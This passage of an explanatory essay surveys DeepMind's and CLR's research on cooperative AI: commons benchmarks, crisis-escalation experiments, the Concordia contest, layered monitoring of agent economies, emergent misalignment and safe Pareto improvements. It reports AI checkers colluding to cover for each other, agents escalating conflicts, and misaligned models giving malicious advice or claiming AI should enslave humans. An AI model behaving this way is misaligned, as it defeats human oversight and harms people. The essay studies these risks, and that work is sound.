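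Hammond and colleagues pointed out that many safety methods, such as having one AI system check another's work, depend on the systems not cooperating. If the two learn to cover for each other, the check fails. In the main models of both groups, the agents' payoffs stood for everything that mattered, so successful cooperation was always good. Those models did not cover agents that cooperate against the wishes of the people who run them.

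### Language models in a commons and in a crisis

The case studies that Hammond and colleagues collected include GovSim, a benchmark similar to DeepMind's 2017 commons model. Piatti and colleagues used it to put 15 language models in charge of shared resources. Depending on the scenario, the agents fished in a lake, grazed animals on common land or ran polluting industries. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

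An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles before the next. Five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one takes 20 while the others take 10, 40 tonnes remain and grow back to 80. If the others respond by also taking 20, the five try to catch 100 tonnes when only 80 are there, and no fish are left to breed. Hammond and colleagues described a similar pattern, in which agents react to one agent's overuse by taking more themselves.

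This supports DeepMind's expectation that capable agents could still ruin a commons. The agents of 2017 had to learn everything by trial and error, while language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including advice on sharing resources. Even so, they did not reliably preserve the shared resource in GovSim. The tests date from 2024, though, and newer models may do better.

An experiment by Rivera and colleagues, also from 2024, comes closest to the wars in CLR's agenda. They had language-model agents control eight countries and tested five models. All five escalated conflicts in some way, and arms races could develop even from neutral starting conditions. The models may have been imitating the way people write about crises, so their escalation does not show that private information or commitment problems, Fearon's main causes of war, were present.

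The right remedy depends on why the models escalate. If they escalate because they cannot rely on each other's promises, better commitment devices might help. If they have learned vengefulness from human writing, developers could change the training data, as Hammond and colleagues suggest. To try to tell these causes apart, an experiment could let the same agents make verifiable promises in some games but not in others.

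### The Concordia contest

In 2024 researchers from both groups tested how well language-model agents cooperate with strangers. Leibo, Clifton and Hammond were among the co-authors of *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, which reports the results of a contest at that year's NeurIPS. The agents described their actions in words, and a "Game Master" decided what happened next. The contest had five settings:

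- friends choosing which pub to go to
- haggling over prices
- communities negotiating to form a state
- workers deciding whether to take collective action
- contestants on a reality show

Entrants wrote a program around a language model that they did not choose, so a team could not win by paying for a more powerful model. The program could, for example, store memories, do calculations or select what information to give the model. Entrants first tested their agents in public scenarios. The organisers then ranked the agents in new scenarios and had the top five play one another.

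As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. The background agents included unconditional altruists, stubborn agents and agents that cooperated only if others did. In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can score well by exploiting partners that always cooperate. The Concordia organisers instead designed scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides, and they based the agent's score on how much of the group cooperated.

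This makes a high score better evidence of cooperation, but the organisers had to decide beforehand which behaviour was cooperative. They welcomed this as a way to avoid comparing people's welfare, yet agents dispute such comparisons when one maximises the total payoff and another cares about equality. A scenario that rewards only mutual gain also cannot show whether an agent would make a threat when it would benefit from one. The contest therefore tested the cooperative skills that interested DeepMind more directly than the temptations that worried CLR.

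Some agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. Both require changing what others do, which is harder than accepting a good offer. LOLA and approximate Markov tit-for-tat were designed to influence partners in this way, but according to Hammond and colleagues, nobody had really applied such methods to language-model agents by early 2025.

### DeepMind's turn to markets

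Google DeepMind's general safety plan gives problems between agents a place of their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides harms into four kinds:

- **Misuse.** A user tells an AI system to cause harm.
- **Misalignment.** An AI system knowingly does something its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes.** An AI system causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks.** Several people, organisations or AI systems cause harm together, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have been enough to prevent it.

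An arms race between countries advised by loyal AI systems would be a structural risk. DeepMind's plan describes structural risks as a much bigger category than the others, in which each risk often needs its own approach. It adds that much of its other technical work would help with them too. Cooperative AI, which Dafoe and colleagues had made into a field, thus became one part of a broader plan.

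Other researchers at DeepMind proposed designing the markets in which AI agents interact. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such a market a "sandbox economy" and classifies it by whether people build it deliberately or it arises as they adopt AI agents, and by whether it is closed off from the human economy or open to it. If nobody plans the market and no barriers exist, AI agents simply take part in the ordinary economy.

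In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) developed this into a safety plan. They argued that general intelligence might first appear in a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. To write a financial report, for instance, one agent could delegate the work to others that search for news, extract figures from company filings and analyse trends. Developers who test each agent separately might miss what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore proposed monitoring for tasks that a group of agents can solve but no member can solve alone.

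The plan by Tomašev and colleagues has four layers: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten and the layers failed independently, only one in 10,000 would get past all four, but if the same weakness defeated every layer, one in ten would. They therefore made their case for the layers conditional on the layers' failures being largely unrelated. Colluding agents could undermine this condition if the monitoring also relies on AI.

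Tomašev and colleagues wanted to choose the rules under which agents interact, whereas DeepMind's researchers in 2017 had mostly studied what agents learn under given rules. Their approach continues the 2020 paper's interest in institutions and addresses a weakness found in DeepMind's Diplomacy study. In that study, agents that punished broken promises could not stop an agent that waited until its partners were weak before breaking its own. A market with audits, reputations and outside enforcement might deter such an agent even when its partners are weak.

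Clifton had been more wary of a world with many powerful AI systems, writing in the agenda that a single dominant system seems preferable at first sight for avoiding conflict, but warning that the full comparison is probably less simple. Tomašev and colleagues see economic reasons to expect many agents, because cheap specialists are good enough for most tasks. Their proposals for governing these agents depend on an authority that can set the market's rules. The proposals would be harder to apply to a threat between rival states' AI systems, because each state might reject the other's rules.

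### CLR's two new agendas

CLR's current priorities are narrower than those in its 2020 agenda. Its *Research* page describes two main agendas, one on the "personas" of language models and one on safe Pareto improvements. It describes the 2020 agenda as still influential, especially for the work on safe Pareto improvements.

#### Malicious personas

A persona is a consistent character that a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant or a villain. CLR's researchers were part of a team that studied what it called emergent misalignment. The team trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of these models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or claimed that AI should enslave humans. In a later version published in *Nature*, the researchers reported that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

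CLR considers malicious personas especially worrying because of s-risks. Rohin Shah had commented on the original agenda that an indifferent AI has no particular reason to make people suffer. A malicious AI might make people suffer even if nobody threatens it and it has nothing to bargain over. This work therefore concerns suffering more directly than much of the 2020 agenda did, but much of the newer work is about one model's character rather than relations between agents.

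CLR also led work on a possible remedy, inoculation prompting. For example, researchers train a model on answers that are all in Spanish and capital letters, but want it to learn only the capitals. During training, they add the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they later remove it, the model answers in capitals but still writes in English. Because the instruction already prompts the model to use Spanish, training changes its general behaviour less. The same method can stop a model from generalising bad behaviour in its training examples.

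The experiments on spite connect this work to the older agenda. If a model learns from games of pure conflict that another player's loss is always good, it might still value such losses when both sides could gain from a deal. This would leave fewer bargains that both accept, as the example of two states with spiteful preferences showed. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had decided to narrow the agenda further to malevolent personas.

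#### Keeping safe Pareto improvements possible

The other agenda develops the 2021 idea of making conflict less harmful without changing what anyone demands. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) explains that this idea is appealing because the parties don't need to agree on what is fair.

An agent might, however, demand more once it knows that a clash will do less harm. In the earlier example of two agents dividing 100 points, each either insisted on 60 or asked for 50 and would settle for 40, and they fought if both insisted. Let p be the probability that the other insists, and let c be an agent's payoff from a fight. Then the agent expects

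- from insisting: 60(1 − p) + cp
- from flexibility: 50(1 − p) + 40p.

If a fight leaves each agent with nothing, insisting is better only when p is below 20 per cent. If a safe Pareto improvement raises the payoff from a fight to 30, insisting is better whenever p is below 50 per cent. The improvement makes each fight less harmful but may cause more of them. The other side may refuse to take part if it expects this.

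DiGiovanni therefore looks for ways to keep the demands unchanged. One possible requirement, *participation independence*, is roughly that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. A stricter one, *foreknowledge independence*, is that the agent's expectations about the other side's participation don't affect its demands either. A program can meet the first requirement even if its designer violates the second by writing in a higher demand because a fight now looks less damaging. DiGiovanni leaves open which requirement agents would impose.

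AI systems or their developers might also rule out these improvements by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible. CLR plans to collect such cases and turn them into advice for AI companies.

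#### Testing current models

CLR has also begun to test whether current language models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni 2026) focuses on unambiguously bad cases. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and acknowledges that current models may be a poor guide to later ones. The tests nevertheless bring CLR closer to DeepMind's practice of observing the agents it wants to understand. CLR said in 2026 that a staff shortage was slowing this work.

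One reader of the agenda asked why powerful AI systems would not work this out on their own. DiGiovanni agreed that they probably would, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify making this more likely, since an early mistake could take away their chance to do so. Another reader expected clever agents to solve the problem with a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable. For example, if an even split of 100 points is fair and the other side demands 60, an agent could accept with a probability just below 50/60, or 83 per cent. The other side would then get slightly less than 50 on average and have no reason to demand 60.

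DiGiovanni replied that the other side may have committed itself before it learned of this policy, because it expected a different one. It would then keep demanding 60, and in this example the two sides would fail to agree in about one case in six.
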